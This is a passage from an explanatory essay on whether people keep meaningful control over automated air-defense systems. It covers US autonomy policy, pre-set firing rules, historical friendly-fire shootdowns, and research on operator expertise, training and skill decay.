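Neither version, as Vincent describes them, changes who may fire, how sure they must be or whether a system needs a person's approval. Operators may notice an indirect effect, because new equipment will arrive sooner. An official who wants to delay it for more testing must now record the delay as a risk. In Vincent's account, the directive has no matching requirement to record the risk of fielding a system too early. Such a requirement would have been useful, given the faulty IFF on the Gettysburg.

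On November 9, five federal departments, including the Pentagon, signed an agreement on using this equipment near civilian aircraft. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Sign Counter-Drone Agreement Led by White House Task Force* (2026) reports that the FAA will quickly assess the safety of proposed systems and can restrict airspace if needed. Such restrictions could help operators more than the memos do, because an unknown track in restricted airspace around a base is less likely to be a passing plane. A lost pilot or a hobbyist may still stray into it.

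An earlier policy, which Hegseth signed on December 8, 2025, did change the decision to fire. According to the Department of War's summary, *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, commanders of bases in the United States may now act against drones beyond the fence line, and unauthorized surveillance counts as a threat. The department deliberately left out "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" and gave commanders 60 days to write procedures for their own bases. How much an operator may decide alone therefore depends largely on the base commander's procedures.

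## Rules set before the attack, and whether they count as human control

A base commander who writes down which drones the crew may shoot at makes part of the decision weeks before anyone fires. All automated defenses depend on choices like this. People make them with maps, flight schedules and colleagues at hand, and the computer applies them later in a fraction of a second. Supporters of these weapons often argue that people control them through these choices, even if nobody has time to judge the individual shot.

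### What people decide in advance

The firing zone is the part of the sky where the system may engage targets. A ship's crew might allow automatic fire only toward a hostile coast and exclude a corridor used by airliners or returning jets. Speed and altitude limits then restrict fire within the zone to tracks that move like missiles. These limits work well only if missiles and aircraft in the area fly differently. In 2003 Patriot's criteria were so broad that a descending British Tornado met them.

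The identity requirement determines how much evidence the system needs before it can fire. Under a strict requirement, it needs some positive sign that a track is hostile, while under a loose one it can fire at anything that doesn't answer an IFF query. The last setting is the mode, which is either automatic or semi-automatic.

People at several levels make these choices. Engineers decide which settings exist and how far a crew can adjust them. Senior commanders write the rules of engagement, which limit when their forces may fire and who may authorize it. Within those limits, a captain or battery commander typically chooses the zones and the mode, and an operator may be able to change a speed limit. Militaries publish little about who may change which setting.

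A sailor who hears that friendly jets are coming back early can act on this only by closing part of the firing zone or by reaching someone who can. A navy could save time by letting any operator narrow the rule but only the captain widen it. However, one confused operator could then open a gap in the defense that a missile could get through, much as a sailor's wrong label made an interceptor destroy itself in the 2017 test.

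### One rule and three tracks

Suppose a destroyer off a hostile coast runs in automatic mode from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. The captain has set it to fire at any track that meets all the conditions in this table.

| Condition | Missile | Airliner off course | Friendly jet with failed IFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 km, on the side facing the coast | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Path will pass within 1 km of the ship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
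| Faster than 250 m/s | Yes (300) | No (230) | Yes (280) |
| Below 1,000 m | Yes (5) | No (10,000) | Yes (300) |
| No friendly military IFF reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the system does | Fires | Holds fire | Fires |

The rule handles the missile correctly, and nobody has to decide during the attack. This is a great advantage against a hypersonic missile that leaves a person 5 seconds to respond.

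The airliner is safe because it is too slow and too high, even though nobody has identified it. Under the same rule, the computer would not have fired on Iran Air Flight 655, which was flying at about 195 meters per second and an altitude of about 3,900 meters when the Vincennes fired. The computer would have used the altitude Aegis recorded rather than the one sailors were shouting.

But the captain may also want to stop missiles that climb and then dive on a ship. If the captain raises the altitude limit to 12,000 meters to catch them, only the speed limit still protects the airliner. Radar measures speed over the ground, so a tailwind of 40 meters per second raises the airliner's measured speed from 230 to 270 meters per second. The system fires because that is over the limit.

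The friendly jet meets every condition, and the system fires at it without malfunctioning. An operator might still veto the shot, but a better rule could make the veto unnecessary. Suppose four jets are due back along a known corridor between 2:00 and 2:40, each with a 2% chance of a failed IFF, so the expected number of silent jets is 0.08. If the crew expects 0.01 missiles there in the same 40 minutes, a silent, fast, low track in the corridor has a 0.08/0.09, or 89%, chance of being a friend. At 4:00, with no jets due, that chance is close to zero.

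The two tracks would look the same on the screen, but the ship should hold fire on the first and shoot at the second. A captain with the flight schedule can build that difference into the rule at 1:00 by requiring approval for shots into the corridor until 2:40. An operator with five seconds probably can't check the schedule. The plan fails if the jets come back at 3:10. On the night the Gettysburg fired at American jets, commanders had reassigned some of the strike aircraft after takeoff. An enemy who discovers the corridor can also send missiles down it.

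A better rule leaves the operator fewer mistakes to catch, but the remaining ones are harder to see. They come from events that the rule's writers did not expect, so the console is unlikely to show any sign of them.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main US policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the requirement covers commanders as well as operators, a captain's judgment in setting the rule can help satisfy it. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

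It classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. An autonomous weapon that an operator can stop is "operator-supervised", and Patriot in automatic mode fits this definition. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon with both automatic and semi-automatic modes counts as autonomous when officials decide whether it needs special approval.

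A "specific target group" means something like one particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a type of aircraft. An officer who approves firing on a raid of 40 drones has selected a specific group. But an officer who lets the system fire at anything small and slow between two villages has only described a class of targets, and the system selects the targets.

The boundary isn't always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent after a particular tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives, leaving it uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one. A similar question arises if an officer approves fire on a drone raid that then splits up over several towns.

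Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Supervised defenses against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt if they target only military equipment and defend a base or vehicle with people in it. The 2023 text extends this exemption to networked defenses, whose weapons may be far from the base they protect, and to supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels.

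Defenses covered by the exemption still need testing, trained operators and a legal review, and their designs must allow for human judgment. Commanders may not use them for other purposes without specific approval. For example, a captain can redraw a firing zone around the ship but can't set the ship's defenses to seek out and attack aircraft on their own.

The directive sets no minimum time for a veto. It requires operator-supervised weapons to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. This helps protect against a gun that won't stop firing, but for a friendly jet, the first hit is already unacceptable damage. A stop button that works only after the first interceptor arrives might satisfy one reading of the phrase and still be too late to save the pilot.

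Some of the requirements address failures that have already killed people. For example, the display must make clear which actions the system will take and which it leaves to the operator. In April 2003 the Patriot officer who ordered launchers to ready apparently didn't realize that the system would then fire by itself. The directive also accepts a trade-off between unintended attacks and failures to engage. Under the directive, reducing the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level doesn't mean "never engaging targets".

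Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. That is wrong if "in the loop" means a person must approve before the weapon fires, because the directive expressly covers weapons that can fire without approval. It may be true in the looser sense that a person activates the weapon and remains responsible for it.

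"Appropriate" has no agreed definition, partly by design. According to Just Security, the United States explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances, including the time available to engage. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes similarly flexible wording from allies. British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Such wording can cover both a captain who deliberates for an hour and an operator who watches for five seconds, so it doesn't settle whether five seconds of watching is enough.

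### The update that was due in September

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), doesn't mention supervised air defenses or set a level of human judgment. The updated directive must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy that AI be reliable and controllable.

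Under the memorandum, a system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action as needed. Switching off a defense after it has shot down a friendly jet counts as corrective action, so copying this definition into the Pentagon's directive would not by itself guarantee a veto before the first hit.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an update by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. Nobody outside the government can know whether a revision will keep the exemption for supervised defenses. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued its work on autonomous weapons, and a new command for unmanned forces is to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

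Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the West Point experiment, had the task of updating the directive as a Pentagon official in 2022. He told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about another revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thinks Congress could help by writing the central role of human decisions into law.

A Senate bill would partly do that. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would require supervision by operators, a way to intervene or end an engagement, fail-safes for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected its targets. The records could be especially valuable, because investigators of the 2003 shootdown of the Navy F/A-18 had no electronic recordings from the Patriot battalion to show what had gone wrong. But the listed requirements don't include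 a minimum time, so a system could offer a way to intervene that nobody is fast enough to use.

### Is switching the system on enough?

Bode and Watts argue that air defenses have gradually made a token human role seem normal. They base this on a catalogue of 28 systems and a closer study of four that shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. As machines took over more tasks, operators were left with a role that is "minimal but impossibly complex". In their account, governments never openly agreed to this role but came to accept it through decades of operating the weapons.

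Bode and Watts want international law to set conditions for meaningful human control. Operators would have to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around them, and be able to question a particular choice instead of simply trusting it. They would also need a way to abort the attack. Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive, and more important than decisions made during development.

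US policy partly supports their claim about what has become normal, since the weapons that leave the least time for judgment are exempt from the most senior review. But this exemption is published, and the 2012 edition of the directive had a similar one, so the norm isn't entirely unspoken in the United States.

Their cases support the conditions better than they support the claim that automation has made human control meaningless. People decided to fire on Iran Air Flight 655 and on the Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, and both times they had misidentified the aircraft. All four cases are failures, so they can't show how often supervised defenses work correctly.

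The opposing view, close to Deveraux's, is that people exercise judgment when they switch the system on and limit what it may do. The captain at 1 a.m. can meet much of Bode and Watts's standard by understanding the system, anticipating its likely mistakes and studying the area, but can't question a targeting choice the computer hasn't made yet. This matters a great deal for the friendly jet but hardly at all for the missile, because any sensible check on the missile would reach the same answer.

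How well this defense of pre-set rules works also depends on how long the rule runs. Suppose a silent friendly aircraft that meets every condition appears on average once in 200 hours, at random. The chance of at least one during t hours is

1 − e^(−t/200)

The chance that the rule will meet at least one case it doesn't fit is about 1% over two hours and about 97% over 30 days. A captain who turns on automatic mode for two hours, after checking the flight schedule, can reasonably expect the rule to fit whatever appears, but one who leaves it on for a month should expect it to fail at least once. The directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend, but it does not specify how often anyone must confirm that a standing rule still fits.

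If the law adopted Bode and Watts's standard and required someone to be able to question every individual targeting choice, a ship might have to give up automatic fire against the hypersonic missile and accept a hit. A narrower version would require such a check only where friendly or civilian aircraft might be present. Before the attack, commanders would then have to keep those aircraft out of the zone or slow the system down.

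### What a guaranteed minimum time would cost

Another proposal would guarantee the operator a fixed time to intervene, such as the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants. The following table shows how such a rule would hamper defenses against incoming munitions without the group's exemption for them.

As in the earlier examples, the equipment needs 8 seconds to prepare a shot and 3 seconds to see whether it missed. The guaranteed time applies once per target, and the system fires as soon as that time ends. Each entry is the number of shots the ship can take, one after another.

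| Guaranteed time | Subsonic missile | Supersonic missile | Hypersonic missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 s | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 s | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The ship loses no shots at the subsonic missile by waiting. With a 5-second wait, it does not lose any at the faster missiles either, but it has only about half a second to spare for its second shot at the supersonic missile and less than a tenth of a second for its only shot at the hypersonic one. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, increasing the wait from 5 seconds to 10 raises the supersonic missile's chance of getting through from 9% to 30%, and the hypersonic missile's from 30% to 100%.

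Guaranteeing operators five seconds has a modest benefit, because that is about enough time to read one track's data but too little to make sense of an unfamiliar situation. The guarantee could therefore give operators the token role that Bode and Watts criticize and make that role legally acceptable.

The wording would matter even more in a large raid. If the five seconds run for all 40 tracks at once, one operator can check only one of them. If each track must get its own five seconds of the operator's attention, the last waits 200 seconds, and most of the raid may have arrived by then.

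Exempting incoming munitions avoids these drawbacks, but the system can only apply the exemption based on its own classification of the target, which may be wrong. Patriot classified both the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles in 2003. If a rule had guaranteed the crews time for aircraft but not for missiles, these errors would have taken away the time they needed to catch them.

For interceptors that a crew can abort in flight, lawmakers could count the flight time toward the minimum. The ship could fire immediately while the crew kept checking during the flight, which lasts 5 to 19 seconds in the earlier examples. Operators would get some time without delaying the first shot, although a mistaken launch would often waste an interceptor. This wouldn't work for guns, or for interceptors that can no longer receive commands.

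### The Pentagon's 90 seconds

Speed also came up in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which refused to allow the use of its AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, illustrated the Pentagon's objection with the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that would leave 90 seconds to respond. Under Directive 3000.09, that under secretary is one of the three officials who review most autonomous weapons before development.

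The Pentagon had earlier asked Anthropic whether it could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental ballistic missile headed for the United States. A defense official told The Washington Post that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had replied in effect that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called that account false and said it had agreed to let Claude be used for missile defense. If Anthropic's account is right, the two sides disagreed less about missile defense than the example suggests.

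Ninety seconds is a long time in air defense, and a limit that short doesn't by itself mean a person has no time to intervene. In the earlier Red Sea example, 75 seconds in the air left the captain 14 seconds to decide. If the 90 seconds run from detection to impact and the other timings are similar, about 29 seconds would remain for the decision. A prepared crew could approve or veto a shot in that time, but a crew that started with no idea what was happening might struggle. A faster missile or a slower interceptor would change the figure.

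They also don't show that the defense needs a model like Claude. Patriot and Aegis already fire automatically using fixed if-then rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any frontier (most advanced) AI model in an autonomous weapon. Such a model might help by recognizing a decoy or an unusual flight path, but the Pentagon would have to show that it does this better than the existing software and rarely makes strange mistakes.

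Anthropic's main argument was that frontier AI systems weren't yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, although Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". This argument and the one about speed can both be right, because a person may be too slow for a task that a machine also does badly. In that case, whether to automate depends on which mistakes the machine makes and how much harm they do.

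Even a fairly unreliable system may be worth using against a missile high above the atmosphere, where almost nothing friendly flies. Firing an interceptor at a harmless rocket test could still alarm a nuclear power. Near an airport, a system that made the same number of mistakes could kill hundreds of people.

### From missiles to people

The case for automatic missile defense depends on more than speed. A missile's movement provides a good deal of information about what it is, and waiting too long may let it kill people on the ship under attack. Attacks on people seldom meet these conditions, because a fighter and a farmer can walk at the same speed along the same road, and an attacker who isn't under fire can usually wait.

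The share of attacks that are mistakes also depends heavily on the proportion of real targets. Suppose a machine correctly identifies 95% of targets and 95% of non-targets. Out of 10,000 fast, low tracks from a hostile coast, 9,900 are missiles and 100 are friendly jets. The machine selects 9,405 missiles and 5 jets for attack, so about one selection in 1,900 is a mistake. If the same machine scans 10,000 people in a town, of whom 100 are fighters, it selects 95 fighters and 495 other people, so 84% of the people it selects are not fighters.

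The hardest case for this distinction is a close attack on a base. Someone running at a gate with a bomb covers the last 50 meters in about 8 seconds, which is less time than the supersonic missile leaves the ship's crew. Guards may urgently need to act fast, but the runner's movement doesn't show whether there is a bomb, since the runner could be fleeing from someone else. A machine gun that quickly fired at everyone who ran toward the gate would also kill people looking for shelter.

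Some existing weapons fall between missile defense and attacks on people. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds enemy radars by their signals and destroys them. A radar reveals itself, as an incoming missile does, but the Harpy searches for its target rather than stopping an attack that will land in seconds. Just Security also describes a UN report on the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, where it may have attacked retreating forces without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drone was acting autonomously. If it was, the need to stop an incoming attack could hardly justify that autonomy, because the forces were retreating.

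The directive's exemption for supervised defenses does not cover weapons that select people as targets. The 2012 edition explicitly ruled out selecting humans, and the 2023 edition limits the exemption to materiel. But in ordinary military usage, materiel includes aircraft, whether or not anyone is aboard, so a supervised defense can qualify for the lighter review and still kill a pilot. It is easier to write a rule that protects people on the ground from such weapons than one that protects people in aircraft.

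## Whether the skill decays, grows or no longer exists

If stopping a mistaken shot takes skill, operators may lose that skill for lack of practice, because the system is usually right and so they seldom need to stop it. One view is that no skill is involved, since a veto within seconds is only a reflex or a formality. Another is that operators can quickly spot what looks wrong on a radar screen, but lose this ability if they don't use it. The skill may also have changed, so that good operators now set sensible rules, question what the system shows them, notice failing sensors and stop further fire after the first bad shot.

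### A "warm body" at the console

An operator has 5 seconds against the hypersonic missile in the earlier examples, which is enough time to act on an existing doubt but not to develop one. The veto is then close to a reflex, and the skill it still requires, pressing a button, doesn't decay.

A veto can also be a formality when the crew has more time. American air and missile defenses have long had to operate under "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody has clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, officials consider the requirement met even if it means little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". If that person never stops a shot, lack of practice can't weaken the veto further.

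But who was at the console has sometimes mattered. In 2003, the officers of Patriot's Alpha battery checked the flight data despite an order to launch. To do that, they had to know what to look for and be willing to delay.

### The blip off Kuwait

The best-known example of a fast, correct judgment at a radar screen comes from the 1991 Gulf War. On February 25, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was near the American battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait when Gloucester's radar detected a fast object leaving the coast 21 miles away. An official British account in The Gazette reports that the operations room team took less than a minute to identify it as a Silkworm anti-ship missile and fire two Sea Dart missiles, which destroyed it. At the speed of the subsonic missile in the earlier examples, the Silkworm would have covered the 21 miles in just under two minutes.

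Michael Riley, the officer watching the radar, had suspected a missile within seconds. Connors writes in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions* that the blip looked just like those of American warplanes returning to their carrier. If Riley had been wrong, the ship might have killed an American aircrew.

Riley said that the missile had been moving faster than the aircraft. But when experts replayed the radar recordings, they found that he couldn't have determined its speed in the time he had. Further analysis suggested that the Silkworm seemed faster because it was flying lower than the jets usually did. It took longer to emerge from the radar clutter from the land, so it was farther out to sea when Riley first saw it clearly. He had watched so many jets come back that he noticed the difference without knowing what it was.

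Riley was right about the missile, but he misunderstood how he had recognized it. If the navy had accepted his explanation, it might have taught other officers to judge speed from the first few blips, even though the radar couldn't show them speed that early.

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experienced people make decisions, uses the incident as an example of insight. Klein collected more than 120 such cases, but a collection of successful insights can't show how often people feel just as sure and are wrong, as members of the Vincennes crew were. The official account credits Gloucester's whole team, so Riley's hunch may not have been the only reason the ship fired.

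Riley's judgment led to a shot, whereas a veto prevents one, but both depend on telling a missile from a friendly jet. An operator with Riley's experience might notice that a supposed missile had first appeared where returning jets usually do. Modern displays could make this harder. *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* (Klein, 1997) lists data already processed by a computer as one of the obstacles to using expertise. A console that removed the clutter and showed only a symbol would also have removed the clue that Riley used.

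The Missouri's crew set its four Phalanx guns to engage automatically, but they didn't fire, according to TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. A Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that the Missouri had launched as a decoy, and some of the rounds hit the battleship. An operator who knew that the Missouri had launched chaff and was in the line of fire could have seen the need for a veto without Riley's skill at reading radar blips.

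### Six seconds a move

Klein's research began with fire commanders, who made more than 80% of their decisions in under a minute. They recognized the kind of situation they were in, thought of a typical response, and carried it out if it seemed workable. They sometimes imagined carrying it out first to see whether it would work, but they rarely compared it with other options.

This kind of recognition can be very fast. Klein and colleagues compared chess games at normal tournament speed, about 2.6 minutes a move, with "blitz" games at about 6 seconds a move. Among ordinary club players, the share of moves that were blunders rose from 11% to 25%. Among experts it stayed about the same, at 8% in slow games and 7% in fast ones. Six seconds is about as long as the crew has against the hypersonic missile, so a person can use expertise in that time. But unlike a chess player, the crew may not see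 everything in play and may misidentify an aircraft whose transponder is broken.

Officers on Aegis cruisers seem to work much like the fire commanders. Klein describes interviews about actual encounters with possibly hostile aircraft. In 87% of 103 cases, the officers worked out what was happening by matching its features to a familiar type of situation. In 12%, they built a story to explain what they saw, for example that an unidentified aircraft was flying erratically because it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier. They compared the strengths and weaknesses of different options in only 4% of 78 decisions about what to do.

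These figures rely on officers' memories of their own thinking, and Riley's case shows that such memories can be wrong. They also don't show how often the officers were right. Officers quickly recognize a real attack by matching its features to a familiar situation, but the Vincennes crew mistook an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas for an F-14 in the same way.

### When to trust a quick judgment

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, worked with Klein for several years to find out when professionals' intuition deserves trust. They had expected to disagree about most of it, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets out two conditions they agree on. The situation must contain cues that are reliably related to what is happening or will happen next, and people must have had a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice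 with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests did, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified the signs they were using, a few of which were the opposite of those in adults. The researchers then used these signs to train new nurses. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because a stock's price already reflects any useful public information.

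Feeling sure cannot replace either condition. Kahneman and Klein warn that people become too confident when weak pieces of evidence repeat one another. This seems to have happened when two Patriot batteries reported the same nonexistent missile in 2003.

Air defense partly meets the first condition. Missiles and aircraft usually differ in speed, height and path, and Kahneman and Klein give warfare as an example of an activity that is uncertain but has regular patterns to learn. However, the system already uses the most obvious patterns. An operator considering a veto is looking for cases where those patterns have produced the wrong result, and those cases differ widely. A transponder may fail, a neighboring radar may create a false track, or two tracks may swap labels. Learning to spot one of these faults may not help with the next, and an enemy can imitate a friendly aircraft.

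The second condition is much harder to meet. About 60 Patriot units deployed for the 2003 invasion, and they shot down two friendly aircraft. At that rate of one mistake per 30 units, a typical crew would have to go through 30 such wars to expect one mistaken shot of its own.

| Task | Reliable cues? | Practice | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing fast chess | Yes | Thousands of games | Within minutes |
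| Spotting infection in a newborn | Yes | Many babies | A blood test |
| Recognizing a missile on radar | Usually | Many aircraft, few missiles | Often clear |
| Catching the system's mistake on a real watch | Sometimes | Almost none | Often unclear |
| Catching a planted mistake in a simulator | As good as the simulation | As much as the schedule allows | Immediate |

People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" from the psychologist Robin Hogarth for situations where feedback misleads people. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid and felt their tongues to check. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and seemed to be right.

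Radar clutter can have a similar but milder effect. Each time sailors delete a false track without harm, the habit seems safer, even though a later track could be a missile.

Kahneman and Klein also point out that a professional can be an expert at one part of a job and a beginner at another, often without noticing where the expertise ends. An operator who has correctly recognized hundreds of aircraft may feel just as sure when judging whether the system has made a mistake, despite never having seen it make one.

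### What a simulator can supply

Trainers can plant mistakes in a simulated raid and immediately tell the crew which ones they caught. This gives operators far more practice than real watches do, but only with mistakes the trainers have thought of and the simulator can reproduce. Hawley considers extreme situations the hardest to simulate, and these are the situations where a skilled person needs to intervene.

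Operators can also become too ready to veto if the system makes mistakes often in the simulator. Suppose 20% of the system's targets in training are friendly aircraft, compared with 2% on a real watch. If the operators' hurried check is right 70% of the time, as in the earlier example, a track that looks friendly has a 37% chance of being friendly in training but only 4.5% on the real watch. Given the earlier 9% threshold for a veto, it is right to veto that track in the simulator but to let the system fire on the real watch.

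Trainers could plant mistakes at the realistic rate of 2%, but the crew would then see only one in every 50 engagements. At ten minutes per engagement, that is more than eight hours of training for one chance to catch a mistake. It may be better to plant mistakes often, tell operators how rare mistakes are in real engagements, and penalize operators for stopping shots at real missiles.

Airport screeners get this kind of practice on the job. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a fictitious weapon to the image of a real bag, then notify the screener that it was a test. Doing the same on a live air defense console would be dangerous because the crew might fire at the false track or dismiss a real missile as another test.

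### What the Navy tried after the Vincennes

The Vincennes disaster led the US Navy to start a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. According to Klein, experienced Navy officers did worse when researchers trained them to scan all the relevant information systematically and review it before deciding, even though more careful checking was one obvious lesson of the disaster. They did better when they could look only at what they needed, in any order, and review it only if necessary.

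This doesn't mean the air defense adviser on the Vincennes was right not to look at the airliner's altitude. The skill is knowing which number is most likely to change the decision, because checking that number takes a few seconds, while a complete review might use up all the time available.

Another part of the program taught officers to question their own explanation of events. In *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (1998), Cohen, Freeman and Thompson describe a method in which officers build a story about what an aircraft is doing, look for evidence that conflicts with it, and consider what they would have to assume to keep believing it. Officers first ask whether the delay is acceptable, whether a mistake would be serious, and whether anything about the situation is unusual. If any answer is no, they act on their first judgment. In tests, officers who had learned the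 method noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternative explanations than those who had not.

In another TADMUS study, *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Entin and Serfaty trained Navy teams to change how they communicated as pressure rose, for example by passing on information before anyone asked for it. These teams improved and did better in simulated battles than teams without the training.

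The experiments show that training can improve how officers handle doubt, at least for a while and in a simulator. They don't show that it prevents mistaken shots at sea, which are too rare for a comparison. A fleet that has learned such lessons also doesn't necessarily keep them. Thirty-six years after the Vincennes incident, the Gettysburg's strike group had completed only two of its ten planned days of training together.

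### One minute of panic

Hawley's part in the Army's inquiry into the 2003 Patriot shootdowns began when the general in charge of air defense at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked how the Army could get soldiers to be alert at the right moment during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers that the Army can't rely on soldiers being alert at that moment. Staying alert while nothing happens is hard mental work, and people check a system less when it has performed well for a long time. When something does go wrong, the crew has to work out what is happening before it can do anything useful.

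The Army had made this worse after the 1991 war by reducing both the experience of Patriot crews and their training. The remaining training focused on certifying soldiers for duty. They practiced set procedures until they could perform them correctly, which the Army's own board of inquiry later criticized as "rote drills". Hawley compares soldiers trained this way to the system's software, since both do well in situations they were prepared for and poorly in others. If the software and the soldier fail in the same unusual situation, the soldier adds little protection.

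Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in fact fully automatic, whatever its mode. Even in semi-automatic mode, a soldier who has learned only to approve the system's recommendations will also approve a mistaken shot.

Training had improved somewhat by 2017. Patriot trainees were learning that the system could be wrong and how to call up data to check its classifications, and they practiced incidents like those of 2003. But the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became really proficient. During tests of new software, crews kept making the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events departed from the script.

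Because turnover is high, soldiers who seem to have lost their skill may often have left the console too soon to develop it. Refresher training helps an expert who is out of practice, but a beginner needs more time in the job and harder cases.

Hawley draws on decades of experience with one weapon, not on a controlled comparison of well-trained and poorly trained crews. He also has doubts about training as a remedy, and writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising such a system. Training may improve a veto without making it reliable.

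Cowen and Williams suggest regular practice with simulated emergencies, and displays that make operators criticize a plan and consider alternatives before accepting it. These measures would keep people involved during long quiet hours, but would be less useful in the last few seconds, when there is no time to criticize a plan.

### What the Red Sea has added

Since late 2023, some American crews have had more real practice than any others in decades. The USS Carney's sailors shot down 19 drones and missiles in ten hours, and could see fairly quickly whether each shot had worked. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, they should have become better at recognizing attacks.

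It is much less clear whether the crews became better at stopping mistaken shots. The Navy has released counts of the drones and missiles its ships destroyed, but it doesn't appear to have published how many shots crews stopped, or how many of those were at friendly aircraft. Shooting down 19 real attackers may have taught a crew to trust the system without giving it any chance to learn when to doubt it.

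Crews also don't automatically learn from what other ships have experienced. By December 2024 the Navy had been fighting in the Red Sea for over a year, but the Gettysburg had been back with its strike group there for only a few days when it fired at two friendly jets. We can't tell from a single incident whether more experience in the area would have prevented this.

### How pilots and endoscopists do without the machine

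Researchers in aviation and medicine have measured how people's skills change when a machine takes over part of their work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they said they rarely practiced it. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

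Pilots who let their minds wander more while the automation was flying also did worse at these mental tasks. The study tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so it can't show how well they had done them before. Still, if air defense operators are similar, their ability to press the right button will last much longer than their ability to keep track of what is in the sky and notice a faulty sensor.

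Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done there without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%).

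This is a drop of about a fifth within months, among doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 examinations. They had probably become used to the machine's help and searched less carefully without it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and something else may have changed at the same time. The clinics' total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier.

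### Why a veto is hard to test this way

In both studies, researchers could take the machine away and watch people do the same job, because a doctor can look for growths without AI and a pilot can fly without an autopilot. That isn't possible with a veto, which is a response to a machine's decision. Testing whether operators can identify tracks by hand would measure some of the knowledge behind a good veto, but not whether they could notice a mistake on a screen that looked right or would act on it.

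The doctors' results are also much easier to count. Before they used AI, they found an adenoma in more than a quarter of their patients, and a laboratory could confirm each one. If a navy's operators went from catching 70% of the system's mistakes to catching 60%, the navy would need about 350 mistakes from before the change and 350 from after to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. If 2% of engagements are mistakes, that is 35,000 engagements in total, more than any navy is likely to have.

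A simulator could provide the 700 mistakes. The navy could test crews right after training and again after one, three and six months on watch, using mistakes they had not seen before. It should also count vetoes of correct shots, because an operator can catch every mistake by stopping every shot. This would show whether the ability fades and how soon crews need more training, but it would overestimate how well they do on a real watch, where nobody has told them to expect a mistake.

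### Doubt as a skill

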